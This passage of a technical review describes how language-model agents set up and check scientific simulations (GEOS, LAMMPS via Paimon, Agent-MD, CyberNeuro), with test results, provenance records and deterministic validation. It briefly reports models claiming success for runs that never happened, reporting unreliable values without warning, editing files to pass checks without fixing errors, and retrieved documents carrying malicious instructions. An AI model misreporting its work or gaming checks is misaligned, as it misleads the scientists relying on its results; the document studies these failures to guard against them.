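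A language model may not know the codes and positions, so experts supply them in plain-text documents called Skills. One lists 26 population codes with their synonyms, so "British" becomes GBR. Another gives the positions of named genes and regions. The others cover research topics, data sources, and the available tools with instructions for filling in the form. A geneticist can read these documents, correct a line and see the effect immediately, without retraining the model.

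Balis and colleagues tested the form on 150 questions. An answer counted as correct only if the populations, chromosomes and regions all matched the reference exactly.

| Documents supplied | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% | 39.3% | 27.4% |
| Populations and regions | 80.0% | 78.7% | 70.7% |
| Research topics and data sources | 57.3% | 48.7% | 40.0% |
| All five | 83.3% | 80.0% | 62.0% |

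Most of the improvement came from the two lookup tables. The paper concludes that they produced the full rise to 83%, but it reports 80.0% with the tables alone. For GPT-4.1-mini, the other documents made the results worse.

With all five documents, every model correctly answered every question that used exact codes or common names. On questions that left out parameters, such as "Check TP53 for mutations", GPT-5.4 scored 76.7%, Claude Opus 73.3% and GPT-4.1-mini 13.3%. On questions with invalid terms, such as a gene name that doesn't exist, the best score was 60%. The full system can ask the user for clarification, but the test doesn't measure whether it would, because it only compares one completed form with one reference answer. Claude Opus 4.6 also wrote the questions, and a genomics specialist checked them.

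A form makes an empty field obvious, but it doesn't reveal that a field contains the wrong gene. Forms also cover only the choices their designers thought of. A form for the JutulGPT reservoir without a field for compressibility would have left that value unspecified, as the technical report did.

Some values should be set by ordinary code once it can measure the data, so that neither the user nor the language model has to guess them. The system first planned 66 parallel jobs for a region of chromosome 11. Once the data had downloaded, the code found only 136 rows and reduced the plan to a single job.

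### Dividing the work between the model and code

The GEOS system of Taverniers and colleagues applies the same idea to a much larger input. Its input file has so many possible elements that a short form cannot cover it, so the developers split the writing between the language model and ordinary code:

1. The language model reads the request and extracts the geometry, fluids, controls and times.
2. Code collects current documentation, similar working input files and a list of construction instructions for the model's prompt. Taverniers and colleagues call this *grounding*.
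3. The language model writes the parts of the file for which no construction rule exists.
4. Code corrects the file's structure. It converts units, repairs references between parts and matches materials to regions of the mesh. This is *normalisation*.
5. Code calculates the starting conditions and builds components such as wells and timed injections from the extracted parameters. This is *synthesis*.

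The starting pressure shows why the last of these steps matters. Before injection, the salty water in the rock should be at rest, so its pressure *p* has to increase with depth *d* according to

d*p*/d*d* = ρ*g*

where ρ is the water's density and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The density itself depends on pressure, temperature and salt content, and GEOS computes it from a fluid model. Suppose a language model writes pressures based on 1,000 kg/m³, but the fluid model gives an average of 1,020. At the bottom of a block 5,000 m deep, the pressure is wrong by 20 × 9.81 × 5,000 ≈ 981,000 Pa, or nearly ten atmospheres. The water then starts to move before anyone injects anything, and the simulation mixes this false flow with the real one.

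The code avoids the mismatch by taking the density from the same fluid model that GEOS uses. It also sets each well's pressure relative to that of the surrounding rock. An injecting well needs a higher pressure than the rock and a producing well a lower one, so an error in the starting pressure can disrupt both.

### The 80-attempt test

Taverniers and colleagues tested the split on two carbon dioxide problems, each covering 365 days. In one, a plume of gas already in the rock rises towards a sealing layer. In the other, one well injects and another produces. They ran four versions of the system ten times on each problem, always with Claude Sonnet 4.6. To be accepted, a run had to finish, pass checks on its physics and match the request.

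| Version | Structurally valid inputs | Accepted: plume | Accepted: two wells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 5/20 | 0/10 | 0/10 |
| With grounding | 20/20 | 0/10 | 0/10 |
| With grounding and normalisation | 20/20 | 0/10 | 0/10 |
| With grounding, normalisation and synthesis | 20/20 | 10/10 | 10/10 |

Documentation and examples were enough for the language model to learn the file format, but not for it to get the physical setup right. Without synthesis, all ten plume attempts in the third version had the wrong starting pressure and temperature. Nine of the ten two-well attempts had well pressures that did not fit the pressure in the rock, and a check stopped the tenth because a pressure was beyond its limit.

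A second comparison shows that normalisation matters, although the table suggests it has no effect. Taverniers and colleagues took 20 grounded inputs saved from the test and processed each with and without normalisation, keeping synthesis on both times. GEOS produced an accepted result for 9 of the 20 inputs without normalisation and for all 20 with it. Every failure happened before the requested simulation took a time step, mostly because the file lacked a calculation of regional pressure. The well controls built by code were correct but could not work without that calculation.

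The 95% confidence interval for 20 successes in 20 attempts runs from 83.9% to 100%, but it applies only to repeats of these two problems. Both problems had influenced the code, so the result does not show how the system would do on a new one. The same group also wrote the construction rules and the acceptance checks, so a misunderstanding of the physics could put the same mistake in both.

The language model also had little chance to correct its errors in this test, because the developers had switched off repair after a failed run to isolate the effect of each component. A model that could query GEOS's fluid model and correct its file after a failed check might produce an acceptable starting pressure without synthesis. The test is therefore good evidence against accepting a language model's first draft, but weaker evidence that fixed rules are the only solution.

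### Construction rules or documentation

Someone who understands both the physics and the simulator has to write each construction rule, and the rule covers only the cases that person foresaw. When Taverniers and colleagues added faults with friction, they had to write a separate procedure for the starting stresses, the fault's permeability and the contact between its two sides. Coding assistants helped them write the code, which probably reduces the effort, but the lead author still had to direct and review the work.

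Rules written for one simulator also don't transfer to another. In separate tests with OpenFOAM, which simulates fluid flow, the group tried a heat-transfer problem that needs 56 consistent files. Even with a complete working example in its prompt, the language model produced only about 43 files, and none of the five attempts ran. With new rules to supply the missing files, all five ran and passed the checks. Rules helped less in simulations of a collapsing column of water, where the model had only written documentation to work from. They raised the pass rate from 10% to 50% for smooth flow and from 10% to 60% for turbulent flow.

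Park and colleagues argue that a system built from predefined tools can run only the simulations somebody has written a tool for. The agents in their system, Paimon, instead write scripts from each package's official documentation, so they can attempt anything the documentation covers. A second language model, the *annotator*, reads each retrieved page and marks the parts relevant to the current task.

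For LAMMPS, a widely used program for simulating the motion of atoms, the annotator raised the share of correct scripts from 1% to 66% in a lithium-ion task and from 42% to 72% in a heat-conduction task. For copper atoms landing on a surface, the share rose from 0 to 19% with the annotator, and to 64% after a critic and stronger models were added. Every submitted script had valid syntax, even in the versions that failed most. In the lithium task, nearly all the early scripts used an option that subtracts the average motion of the selected atoms instead of that of the whole system, an error that lets the run finish but makes the result wrong.

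Both systems therefore learned the input format from documentation far more easily than the physics. But Paimon's higher scores show that a language model can sometimes learn the physics from documentation too, at least when the program is popular and the model has help reading the documentation. The copper task was difficult partly because the rule for choosing the landing region was on the documentation page for a different command.

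Paimon also still needs experts. It relies on written procedures that specify details such as the number of atoms, the time step and the length of the run. Experts can write these faster than code, and a language model can extract them from a published article. When Paimon did this for a solid battery material, the user had to point out that the atomic structure lacked the disorder among its negative ions. Park and colleagues also say that systems like theirs would benefit from more fixed mechanisms, with agents handling what is inconvenient to specify in advance. This division seems sensible because code is worth writing for calculations that recur and have a known answer, such as a starting pressure. Documentation can cover unusual requests, which then need closer checking.

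### The assumption log and its gap

However an assistant fills the gaps, the user needs to know which values they did not choose. An *assumption log* lists these values. JutulGPT and the GEOS system both keep one, but the two logs contain different things.

| Where the value came from | In JutulGPT's log? | In the GEOS system's log? |
|---|---|---|
| A language model's deliberate assumption | Yes | No |
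| A default that a construction rule supplied | JutulGPT has no such rules | Yes |
| A simulator default that nobody considered | No | No |

The GEOS system cannot log the values that the language model adds, because the file the model returns does not mark which numbers came from the request. If the user gives a porosity of 0.2 and the model adds a rock stiffness, the file presents both values in the same way. The user therefore cannot tell whether a short log means that the request was complete or that the language model filled most of the gaps. The system also applies logged defaults without requiring the user's approval.

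JutulGPT's log records the language model's deliberate choices, but it omitted the reservoir's compressible fluids because the agent had not made an assumption about them. Lie and colleagues propose a checklist for each type of simulation, listing the choices it leaves to defaults. The agent would have to log each choice or ask the user to confirm it.

Taverniers and colleagues propose recording where every value came from and keeping that record through each later change. A partial version would be easy to build. Code could compare the finished file with the request and the log, and mark any value found in neither as unexplained. It could also list the settings missing from the file, because the GEOS documentation gives their defaults. But the full list would be too long for anyone to read, so an expert would still have to decide which defaults could change the scientific result.

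## Coordinating the steps and keeping a record of them

The input file is only one product of a workflow that may involve several programs and run for days. Developers have tried at least four ways for the orchestration layer to choose the next step.

| Design | What chooses the next step | What happens in an unforeseen case |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed graph | Coded rules that read the status of each stage | The workflow stops and a person takes over |
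| Planner | A language model that writes subtasks as it goes | The model improvises |
| State machine with typed state | A language model that reads a structured record | The model improvises, but code limits what it can give to the tools |
| Rules with a model on call | Coded rules | The rules pause the work for a language model or a person to review |

### Four ways to choose the next step

The GEOS system of Taverniers and colleagues uses a fixed graph. Each node is a job, such as building the mesh or running the simulator, and each line is a permitted move between jobs. After every job, ordinary code reads the job's status, the type of any error, the check results and the number of retries, and picks the next job. The same inputs always lead to the same choice, so developers can test the paths in advance.

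In one such test, the request required two features that the installed version of GEOS cannot combine: a well inside the model and faults that the simulator creates at run time. The rules sent the request to a person before the language model wrote any input. This was possible only because the developers already knew about the conflict. The structural check does not catch this conflict, so an input file with both features passes the check and then fails before the first time step.

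In Paimon, Park and colleagues' atomistic simulation system, GPT-5 acts as a planner and makes these decisions. The planner first retrieves a written procedure, asks the user about anything unclear and outlines the work. It then creates subtasks one at a time. Each specifies an instruction, the earlier subtasks it depends on, the agent that will do it and the outputs that agent must return. After reading the agent's report, the planner can continue, return to an earlier stage or drop a subtask.

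A planner can follow a conditional instruction that nobody has turned into code, but unlike a coded rule, it may not do the same thing every time the condition arises. In Paimon's procedure for measuring how fast lithium ions move through a battery liquid, the planner is supposed to extend the simulation if a straight line fits the data too poorly (an *R*² below 0.97). This happened in seven of 30 real runs. The planner extended the simulation in three, reported the unreliable value with a warning in another three, and reported it without a warning in one. The user had asked for a "quick" simulation, which may have influenced the planner.

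A state machine is a set of possible states with rules for moving between them. Millison, Sleeman and colleagues (2026), in *State Machine Structured Agents for Physical Science Reasoning*, built one to study the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm surface water north and returns cold water at depth. Its simulator divides the ocean into six boxes and takes 41 physical parameters. They define the controller as

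*M* = (*S*, Σ, δ, *s*₀, *F*, *T*)

where *S* is the set of allowed states, Σ the incoming signals such as results and errors, δ the function that chooses the next state, *s*₀ the starting state, *F* the current objective and *T* the available tools. The state is *typed*, meaning that every entry has a declared kind and code rejects values of the wrong kind. The tools have typed inputs too, with physical limits on their values.

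In a conventional state machine, the transition function δ is a fixed table. Here δ is a language model, so the code limits the inputs to the simulator but does not fix the order of the steps. The main benefit is that the agent has a reliable record of what it has already tried.

Millison and colleagues compared this agent with a conventional grid search and with a version that passed only text messages between steps. They asked ten questions, such as how much fresh water would shut the circulation down. The agent with typed state gave the same answer as the grid search on five questions, and used 42 simulations in total, compared with 208 for the grid search. The text-only version matched the grid search on one question, but timed out on that one. It often reran simulations.

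The saving in simulations may partly reflect the agent stopping too early. Three of the five matching answers were that nothing changed, which is also what an agent would conclude if it stopped before finding a change. On those questions, the grid search ran between 11 and 38 simulations, and the agent ran between four and six. On another question, the agent ran two simulations and chose the opposite direction from the grid search. Millison and colleagues describe the test as small and formative, which fits the evidence better than their abstract's claim that structured state is "a key enabler of reliable" assistants.

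The fourth design keeps the language model out of routine work. In *Agent-MD*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) simulated how the clay montmorillonite loses water as the air around it dries. They studied five versions of the clay at relative humidities of 90%, 30% and 10%, for a total of 15 combinations. Each simulation at a lower humidity had to start from the accepted final state of the one before.

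A language model helped plan this campaign, and a researcher approved the plan. Ordinary code then ran each simulation in segments. After each segment, it measured how much the water content and the spacing of the clay sheets were still changing, then continued, accepted the result or paused for review. For example, the total water content could vary by no more than 3% of its mean over the last million steps. The 15 simulations needed between 2 million and 42 million steps each, so no fixed length would have suited them all. The code completed 120 segments without calling a language model.

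It did pause one simulation for review, because of a mistake in its own rules. The rules limited the number of steps at each humidity, but the code compared this limit with the simulator's running total, which included 42.1 million steps from the previous humidity. It therefore stopped the simulation at 60.1 million steps, although only 18.0 million were at the current humidity. Once the count was corrected, the simulation continued from where it had stopped and passed after another 6 million steps. Software applies coded rules consistently, including any mistakes their developers made.

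Wang and colleagues later gave GPT-5.5 the evidence from this incident and an earlier one, but not the known explanations. It diagnosed both correctly, though two cases are too few to estimate how often it would succeed. During a live campaign, the model could only recommend an action. Code would check the recommendation against a list of permitted actions, and the only setting the model could change was the length of the next segment. If the model failed to answer, the case would go to a person.

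Wang and colleagues argue that consulting a model after every segment would add delay, cost and variability, but they did not measure any of these. None of the four studies compares its design with another's on the same task. The choice between rules and a planner probably depends on how much of the work developers can foresee. Rules suit a long campaign that repeats the same cycle, while a planner is more useful when the next step may change with each result.

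### How errors add up over many steps

Even a small error rate matters in a long workflow. If each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*, the whole workflow succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. With 20 steps that each succeed 95% of the time, this is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

so almost two runs in three contain at least one error. Now suppose that a check after each step catches and repairs four errors in five. The chance of an uncorrected error falls from 5% to 1% per step, and the workflow succeeds with probability

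0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

To succeed 90% of the time, each of the 20 steps would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

This calculation assumes that all steps have the same error rate and fail independently, that any uncorrected error ruins the result, and that the checks never damage correct work. Real workflows can do better or worse than this. Some errors are harmless, and errors may cluster, for instance when one confusing request causes several steps to fail. For the same error rate per step, clustering leaves more runs free of errors. But a check based on the same misunderstanding as the language model's output will miss the same error every time, so its average success rate may be a poor measure of how well it catches the errors that matter most.

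It also matters where the checks are. Suppose the same workflow has only one check, at the end, which rejects four wrong results in five. It would accept the 36% of runs that are correct, reject 51%, and accept the other 13% even though they are wrong. If the system started again after every rejection, 74% of the results it finally accepted would be correct, and each accepted result would take about two full runs. Checking every step gives 82% correct results and lets the system repair errors before later steps build on them.

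### Paimon's staged test

Park and colleagues measured this effect in Paimon's lithium-ion workflow. A complete run takes about 12 hours on a graphics processor, too long to repeat hundreds of times, so they split the workflow into five stages and put a gate after each:

1. Build a box containing the right numbers of solvent and salt molecules.
2. Let the liquid settle, with hydrogen atoms given the heavier mass of tritium so that the simulation can take longer time steps.
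3. Restore the normal hydrogen mass and let the liquid settle again.
4. Choose a suitable starting point from that simulation and set up the main run.
5. Calculate from the main run how fast the lithium ions spread.

When Paimon passed a gate, it received a result that the researchers had computed beforehand, so it could continue without waiting for the simulation.

The basic version completed all five stages in 29.7% of 300 runs. Park and colleagues then added three parts in turn. A *file contract*, a set of rules for passing data between agents, raised the pass rate of the fourth stage by 29.9 percentage points among runs that reached it. A committee of critics that reviews each subtask raised the pass rate of the last stage by 14.8 points. A memory of earlier successful runs raised the overall success rate by 6.4 points. With all three, Paimon completed 74.7% of runs, and letting the models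 reason for longer increased this to 90.0%.

The table shows the average pass rate per stage implied by these figures, and the estimated success rate for a workflow twice as long with the same average.

| Version | Five stages | Average per stage | Ten stages (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 29.7% | 78% | 9% |
| All three parts | 74.7% | 94% | 56% |
| All three parts, more reasoning | 90.0% | 98% | 81% |

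Park and colleagues likewise conclude from the falling pass rates that reliability in a workflow of one length does not carry over to a longer one. They therefore expect both better models and better architecture to remain necessary.

The 90.0% figure applies only to this workflow and comes from 100 runs with a single solvent. Its 95% confidence interval is about 83% to 94%. The staged test used the same prepared results every time, so it could not show how Paimon would respond to problems in real simulation results, such as the poor straight-line fits in the seven runs described above.

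### One agent or several

Park and colleagues tested Paimon with real simulations by running the whole workflow 30 times, with the file contract and critics but without the memory. Twenty-two runs had no errors, four had benign errors, four had silent errors and none had loud errors.

They then gave the same task to a single GPT-5 agent that had all the written procedures, tools and instructions in one context. It passed 17 of 30 runs. Twelve runs had silent errors, and one had a loud error, an impossible value caused by a wrong unit conversion. Paimon passed 26 runs if its benign errors count as passes, compared with the single agent's 17. If the two systems were equally reliable, a difference at least this large would occur in about 2% of such comparisons.

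The cause of the improvement is less clear. The two systems differed in more than the number of agents, since Park and colleagues do not mention a critic among the single agent's parts, and the extra review could explain some of the gain. Paimon had also made the same kinds of silent and loud errors as the single agent, such as choosing the wrong starting point for the main simulation.

Park and colleagues warn that they did not try to build the best possible single agent, and that their result does not show that several agents are generally more reliable. They also note that single agents are becoming more capable and avoid the overhead of coordination. Their single agent produced 55% as many GPT-5 output tokens as Paimon, but it sometimes used more computing time. In four runs it skipped the heavier hydrogen mass, which doubled the length of the first settling simulation.

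Splitting the work did make errors easier to find. To classify the single agent's mistakes, the researchers had to read one long transcript, while Paimon's records were already divided into subtasks, each with a stated goal. This would matter even if a better single agent made no more mistakes than Paimon, because somebody would still have to find its mistakes.

### How retries can do harm

The simplest response to a failed step is to try again. This helps with random failures, but each new attempt gives a wrong result another chance to pass the check.

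Suppose a language model gets a difficult step right half the time, and a check accepts all correct attempts but also one wrong attempt in five. After one attempt, the system has accepted a correct result 50% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time, and has rejected the other 40%. If it keeps trying until something passes, the share of wrong results rises to

0.10 / (0.50 + 0.10) ≈ 17%

The retries have turned some visible failures into undetected errors. This may be worse if the model receives the reason for the rejection, because it can then change whatever triggered the check without fixing the real mistake.

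A retry can also break something that was working. In GEOS, an *event* is an entry in the input file that schedules an action, such as running a solver or saving results. While developing their system, Taverniers and colleagues had a language model rewrite a whole input file to remove some warnings about events. The rewrite removed the warnings but also deleted the event that ran the solver, so GEOS exited without taking a time step. This was easy to notice because there were no results. If the rewrite had changed a rock property instead, the run might have finished normally.

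### Limited local repair

Taverniers and colleagues responded by limiting how much of an existing file a repair can change. For an input file supplied by the user, the procedure is:

1. If the developers have written a correction for this error, ordinary code applies it.
2. Otherwise, the language model receives the request, the input file and the simulator's error messages, and proposes one edit. It must name the exact setting or element to change. It can delete an element only if nothing else in the file refers to it.
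3. Code applies the edit to a copy of the file and checks the copy's structure, its physical values and whether the required content is still there. If the copy fails, the current file stays as it was.
4. If the same error returns in the same place, the system cannot repeat the edit that failed to fix it. It can try something else until it reaches a limit, and then it passes the problem to a person.

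The general limit is 20 corrections, or 18 for serious errors. The system allows only two after a completed simulation fails its checks.

An agent has to remember its failed repairs to avoid repeating them. Paimon, however, clears an agent's memory before retrying a failed subtask, and normally retries only once. Clearing the memory may help an agent that has followed a bad line of reasoning, but the agent may also make the same mistake again.

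The rules are looser for files that the language model wrote itself. The model may rewrite the whole file, and code then checks that it has not removed a type of solver, a type of starting condition, a required section or all the wells. The published list does not mention single events, so a rewrite might still remove one. The later checks would reject a run that took no time steps, but they might not detect the loss of something less important to the simulation.

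Taverniers and colleagues tested local repair by deliberately breaking working input files in three ways:

- They broke the reference that connects an injection well to its controls.
- They removed a table describing how easily gas moves through rock that also contains water. The request stated the missing values.
- In a model that combines fluid flow with rock deformation, they replaced the name of the solver for the solid rock with one that did not exist.

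All three damaged files stopped the simulator when repair was switched off. When it was on, the language model fixed each file with a single edit, and the results passed every check. For the third file, the researchers compared pressure, stress and displacement in five regions at 33 times, and all 495 comparisons matched the original simulation. When they ran the undamaged files with repair on, the system left them unchanged.

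These results show that the procedure can work, but not how often it does, because Taverniers and colleagues chose the three defects to match existing repair paths. Each defect caused an obvious error, was confined to one place in the file, and could be fixed using information in the file or the request.

### Passing data between tools

Many errors occur when one program reads another's output. In Paimon, one agent runs the molecular dynamics program LAMMPS, and another analyses the results with the package Freud. The main simulation starts from the saved frame whose density is closest to the liquid's average over the last 0.2 nanoseconds, so the second agent first has to calculate that average and find the frame.

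In the basic version, the Freud agent read the LAMMPS log directly and had to work out what it contained. It sometimes made a wrong assumption about the log and chose the wrong frame. The main simulation could still run normally from that frame, but at the wrong density.

The file contract requires each agent to save its results in a standard format, with a description of what they mean and links to related files. The next agent reads this description before writing code to process the data. After Park and colleagues introduced the contract, errors of this kind disappeared from the fourth stage of the test.

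The description has to cover more than names and units. Simulations of liquids often use a box that repeats in every direction, so an atom that leaves on the right comes back in on the left. A program can save either the atom's position inside the box or its full path through the repeated boxes. Both are lists of coordinates in the same units, but only the full path shows directly how far the atom has travelled. An analysis that treats one as the other will give the wrong speed for the lithium ions.

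With the file contract, each agent only has to describe its own output. The alternative is to write a converter for each direction between every pair of programs, which could mean up to 5 × 4 = 20 converters for five programs. However, a language model writes each description, and the next agent will probably accept any mistakes in it. Paimon therefore uses ordinary code to report some facts about each structure independently, including its composition, its volume and whether any two atoms are impossibly close together.

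General standards for connecting tools do not solve this problem. The Model Context Protocol, which many agents use, specifies how an agent finds and calls a tool and what inputs the tool takes. *From Models to Scientists* (Gao, Zhu and Zitnik, 2025) points out that it does not specify how to coordinate several tools or interpret specialised scientific data. The paper's framework, ToolUniverse, checks the inputs to more than 600 scientific tools and returns the outputs in a standard structure. This makes outputs easier to read, but a correctly structured list can still contain the wrong kind of coordinates.

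### Memory and retrieval

An assistant can also pass information from one project to the next. Paimon's memory stores a summary and the main scripts from each past run. When a new subtask resembles an old one, the planner can give the old record to the agent as an example. This improved results slightly at every stage of the test.

The conditions were close to ideal because the memory held three runs that had passed all the gates, all from the same workflow with a different solvent. In everyday use, people may not know which past runs contain silent errors, and an agent that copies a faulty script will repeat its mistake. Even correct examples can mislead a model. In Cao and colleagues' tests of solver settings, one model appeared to stay too close to the values in its examples.

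AISAC, the Argonne system of Bhattacharya and Som, stores past conversations and results but uses them in a new task only when the user asks. This prevents an assumption from one project from carrying over unnoticed into another, but the user has to remember that a useful earlier run exists.

AISAC also restricts retrieval. Each helper agent can search only its assigned document collections, and the system can limit how many results come from any one document. AISAC updates the search index only when a user tells it to, so users can tell which documents an agent could have consulted at a given time, but the index may become outdated. For a simulator such as GEOS, whose input rules change between releases, an outdated index could supply instructions for the wrong version. Retrieved documents can also contain malicious instructions. A record of the search would help trace these instructions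 but would not prevent them.

### Tracing a reported number back to the request

To track provenance, AISAC records every message, agent output, tool call and document search. For each call, it also stores which agent made the call, the agent's role, the model configuration and server used, and how many levels of delegation separated the agent from the original request. Every call goes through shared code, so developers do not have to write new logging when they add an agent. Users can watch the events live or inspect them later.

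Bhattacharya and Som have not yet tested the complete system on representative scientific work, so no one has measured how much these records help people find errors. They also list fixing and reporting the exact model version as future work. Without a fixed version, repeating a recorded request may produce a different answer because the model has changed.

To show where a particular number came from, the record has to link each result to the data and the process that produced it. Even a complete list of events may not include these links. PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, is a standard for recording them. It describes *entities*, such as files and values, *activities* that use or create them, and *agents*, which are the people, organisations or software responsible for the activities.

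The carbon dioxide request from the first section could have this record:

| Entity | Activity that produced it | What the activity used |
|---|---|---|
| Reported mass of stored carbon dioxide | Extraction by a script | Saved simulation results |
| Saved simulation results | GEOS run | Input file and mesh |
| Injection schedule in the input file | Construction by coded rules | Rate of 2 kg/s, stop at day 1,460 |
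| Rate and stopping day | Interpretation by a language model | The user's request |

A reader can trace the reported mass back to the user's words by following the table down. The GEOS system saves most of the files in this chain but does not yet link every value to its origin. A related standard, RO-Crate, bundles research files with a machine-readable description, so another scientist could receive the whole chain in one package.

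Software can also accept or reject a file based on its provenance. In the earlier incident that Wang and colleagues gave to GPT-5.5, a saved simulation of the clay at 70% humidity looked complete and had plausible labels, but it came from an early trial of the software. The approved campaign went straight from 90% to 30% humidity. A program that picked the newest or most complete file might have started from it. Agent-MD requires each new humidity to start from the accepted result of the previous one, so the file was not eligible.

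This kind of check confirms a file's history but not whether its contents are correct. If the language model had misread the injection rate, every connection in the carbon dioxide record would still be correct, and the table would trace the wrong mass back to the right request. Finding that mistake requires a fidelity check.

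## Checks that ordinary code can make

The GEOS system of Taverniers and colleagues applies five kinds of deterministic check to each simulation. Three test the input file before the simulator starts, and two test the results.

| Check | Question | Example | An error that can still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Does the file follow the simulator's format? | All required elements are present | A negative rock density |
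| Admissible values | Are the values physically possible, alone and together? | Injection pressure is below the rock's fracture pressure | A realistic injection rate that nobody requested |
| Input fidelity | Does the file match the request? | Injection at 2 kg/s stops on day 1,460 | A time step too long for an accurate result |
| Physics of the result | Does the computed behaviour obey physical laws? | Stored mass rises by the mass injected | A correct simulation of the wrong schedule |
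| Output fidelity | Do the results match the request or a trusted reference? | The requested mass is in the rock at shutoff | An error in a quantity that neither of them fixes |

The structural check compares the file with the format rules that come with GEOS. It catches a misspelled setting but not a negative density, which is still a number in the right place.

The check on admissible values tests numbers individually and in combination. For example, the pressure in an injection well must be higher than in the surrounding rock, or nothing will flow in, but lower than the estimated pressure at which the rock would fracture. These limits vary between reservoirs, so a value that is reasonable in one can be impossible in another.

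Input fidelity is harder to check in code because the right value depends on what the user asked for, not on physics. Some of these checks are loose. One passes if any permeability value in the file is within a factor of 12 of the requested value. If the user asks for 100 millidarcies, one value between about 8 and 1,200 is enough. This check catches a confusion of darcies with millidarcies, a factor of 1,000, but not two layers of rock with their values swapped.

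After the run, the physics checks test the computed behaviour. The mass of carbon dioxide must not fall during injection, the shares of pore space that gas and water occupy must add up to one, and the ground must move in the right direction as the pressure changes. The output fidelity checks compare the saved results with the request. They check the stored mass, whether the simulation lasted long enough, and whether it saved everything the user wanted.

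Taverniers and colleagues use one library of physics checks for all their problems but define the fidelity checks separately for each evaluation, so a new kind of request needs new fidelity checks. These checks also need a reliable copy of what the user asked for. If a language model extracts the wrong rate from the request and the code checks against that rate, the input and the results can both match the wrong number.

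### When evidence is missing

Each physics check gives a pass, a warning or a failure, unless the code skips it because it does not apply to the problem. If a saved result is missing, or the code crashes while evaluating a check, the report is incomplete. The GEOS system accepts a simulation only if the simulation finished, at least one physics check applied, all the physics checks that applied passed, and all the required fidelity checks passed.

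If a bad output setting stops GEOS from saving the stored mass, the mass-balance check cannot run. A system that accepted every run without a failed check would accept this one. Under the stricter rule, the missing mass is enough to withhold acceptance. Only a failure with diagnostic information can start an automatic repair, which makes sense because a missing result gives a language model little information about what to change.

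This rule has a gap because the code can skip checks it should run. The code chooses checks from a profile of the problem. If the profile described a simulation of flow and rock deformation as flow only, the code would skip the deformation checks and could still accept the run.

### Why a model's report of success is not evidence

A language model can report success for a simulation that never ran, because it misread a log or wrote the text that usually follows a command. *CyberNeuro*, the system for analysing brain images, therefore lets a language model plan the work but not certify it.

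After a tool finishes, ordinary code checks that the expected files exist, that it can open them, and that their contents follow the rules for that type of data. It also checks that the tool has not fallen back on demonstration data. A run that exits normally but produces no genuine output counts as a failure. For each run, the system records the exact command, the exit code and a digital fingerprint of every input and output, so a user can later confirm which file the run produced.

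The developers tested these output checks by removing them and giving the system four malformed inputs for image conversion. None of the conversions produced an image, but all four ended with exit code 0, which usually means a program finished normally, and the system reported them as complete. A language model's summary of those exit codes would have been just as misleading. With the checks restored, the system blocked all four and accepted all 13 valid conversions.

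The test demonstrates a simple failure with a simple remedy, but it is too small to measure the check's accuracy precisely. A check that caught only 40% of such cases would still catch all four in about one of every 40 tests, and the results for the 13 valid conversions are compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 25%.

Checks before the run cut the median time to rejection from 112.2 seconds to 0.9 seconds, without changing which cases the system finally rejected. The time saved could matter a great deal for a simulation that takes days.

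*CyberNeuro* is more lenient than the GEOS system about warnings. The standard validator for brain-image data found no errors in its ten converted datasets but gave 612 warnings, which the system kept in its reports without blocking the results. Blocking every result that had a warning would probably have stopped most of this work. To decide whether a warning should block a result, developers have to measure how often that warning indicates a real problem.

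### What the GEOS checks missed

The carbon dioxide request shows why a physics check cannot replace a fidelity check. During development, the language model wrote input files that injected 10 or 5 kg/s instead of 2 and did not stop on day 1,460. At 10 kg/s until day 3,650, the injected mass is

10 kg/s × 3,650 days × 86,400 s/day = 3,153,600,000 kg

This is 12.5 times the requested amount. The mass-balance check still passed because it compares the increase in stored carbon dioxide with the mass that the simulation injected, and both were wrong by the same factor.

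A run with the wrong schedule could also pass the simulator that Lie and colleagues use to decide whether results are physically valid. JutulGPT's questions to the user and its log of assumptions would not help if the model misread a number that the user gave.

Taverniers and colleagues also put seven defects, one at a time, into a working input file for a simulation of flow and rock deformation. They switched off the input checks to see which defects the solver and the physics checks would catch by themselves.

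| Defect | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Negative stiffness | The solver stopped at the start |
| Poisson's ratio of 0.95 (ordinary solids cannot exceed 0.5) | The solver stopped at the start |
| Reference to a region that does not exist | The solver stopped at the start |
| Mineral grains softer than the rock they form | The solver stopped at the start |
| Porosity of 1.8, so that the rock is 180% empty space | The run finished, and a physics check failed |
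| Sealing layer as permeable as the storage rock | The run finished and passed |
| Negative density of the solid rock | The run finished and passed |

The negative density passed because the fluid's density was the only density in the saved results. In the full system, the check on admissible values rejects the negative value before the run.

The defect in the sealing layer is more worrying, because the layer is meant to keep the gas underground and no longer acts as a seal. Yet its permeability is a normal value for rock, and the results matched those of the correct model over the simulated period. To catch the error, code has to compare each layer's permeability with the value requested for that layer. The loose permeability check described above misses it because the correct value still appears elsewhere in the file.

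In a separate test, the researchers gave 15 impossible or inconsistent values directly to the physics checks. The checks caught all 15 and raised no false alarms on the original values, which confirms that they work when they receive the right numbers. The test did not cover the code that extracts those numbers from the simulator's files, and the checks cannot catch an error in a quantity that this code does not extract.

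One more run passed every physics check and was still inaccurate by the researchers' own standard. They took a working simulation, increased its first time step from 1,000 seconds to 1,000,000 (about 11.6 days), and switched off a procedure that stabilises the solver. They then measured the difference from the original as

*d* = ‖Δ*q* − Δ*q*₀‖ / ‖Δ*q*₀‖

where Δ*q* is the change in pressure, stress or displacement since the start of the altered run, Δ*q*₀ is the same change in the original run, and ‖ ‖ measures the size of a change over a whole region. A minimum value for the denominator prevents division by almost nothing. The largest difference was 8.57%, roughly as if a pressure rise of 1 MPa had come out as 1.09 or 0.91. The limit was 1%.

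Nothing in the altered run was physically impossible, so only comparing it with the original revealed the difference. A researcher with a new question would have no original run to compare with. The original might also be inaccurate, since Taverniers and colleagues have not yet established how much numerical error it contains.

### Verification and validation

Engineers divide the question of whether to trust a simulation into two parts, as do standards from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. *Verification* tests whether the program solves its equations accurately. *Validation* tests whether those equations describe the real system well enough for the purpose, which requires measurements. "Validation" has a narrower meaning here than in "validation layer".

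The best test for verification is a problem with a known exact solution. Taverniers and colleagues used a column of wet, porous material with a load on one end. Water drains out through that end, so the pressure falls and the column shortens. They compared GEOS with the exact solution at four times and recorded the largest error at any of them:

| Cells | Longest time step | Error in pressure | Error in displacement |
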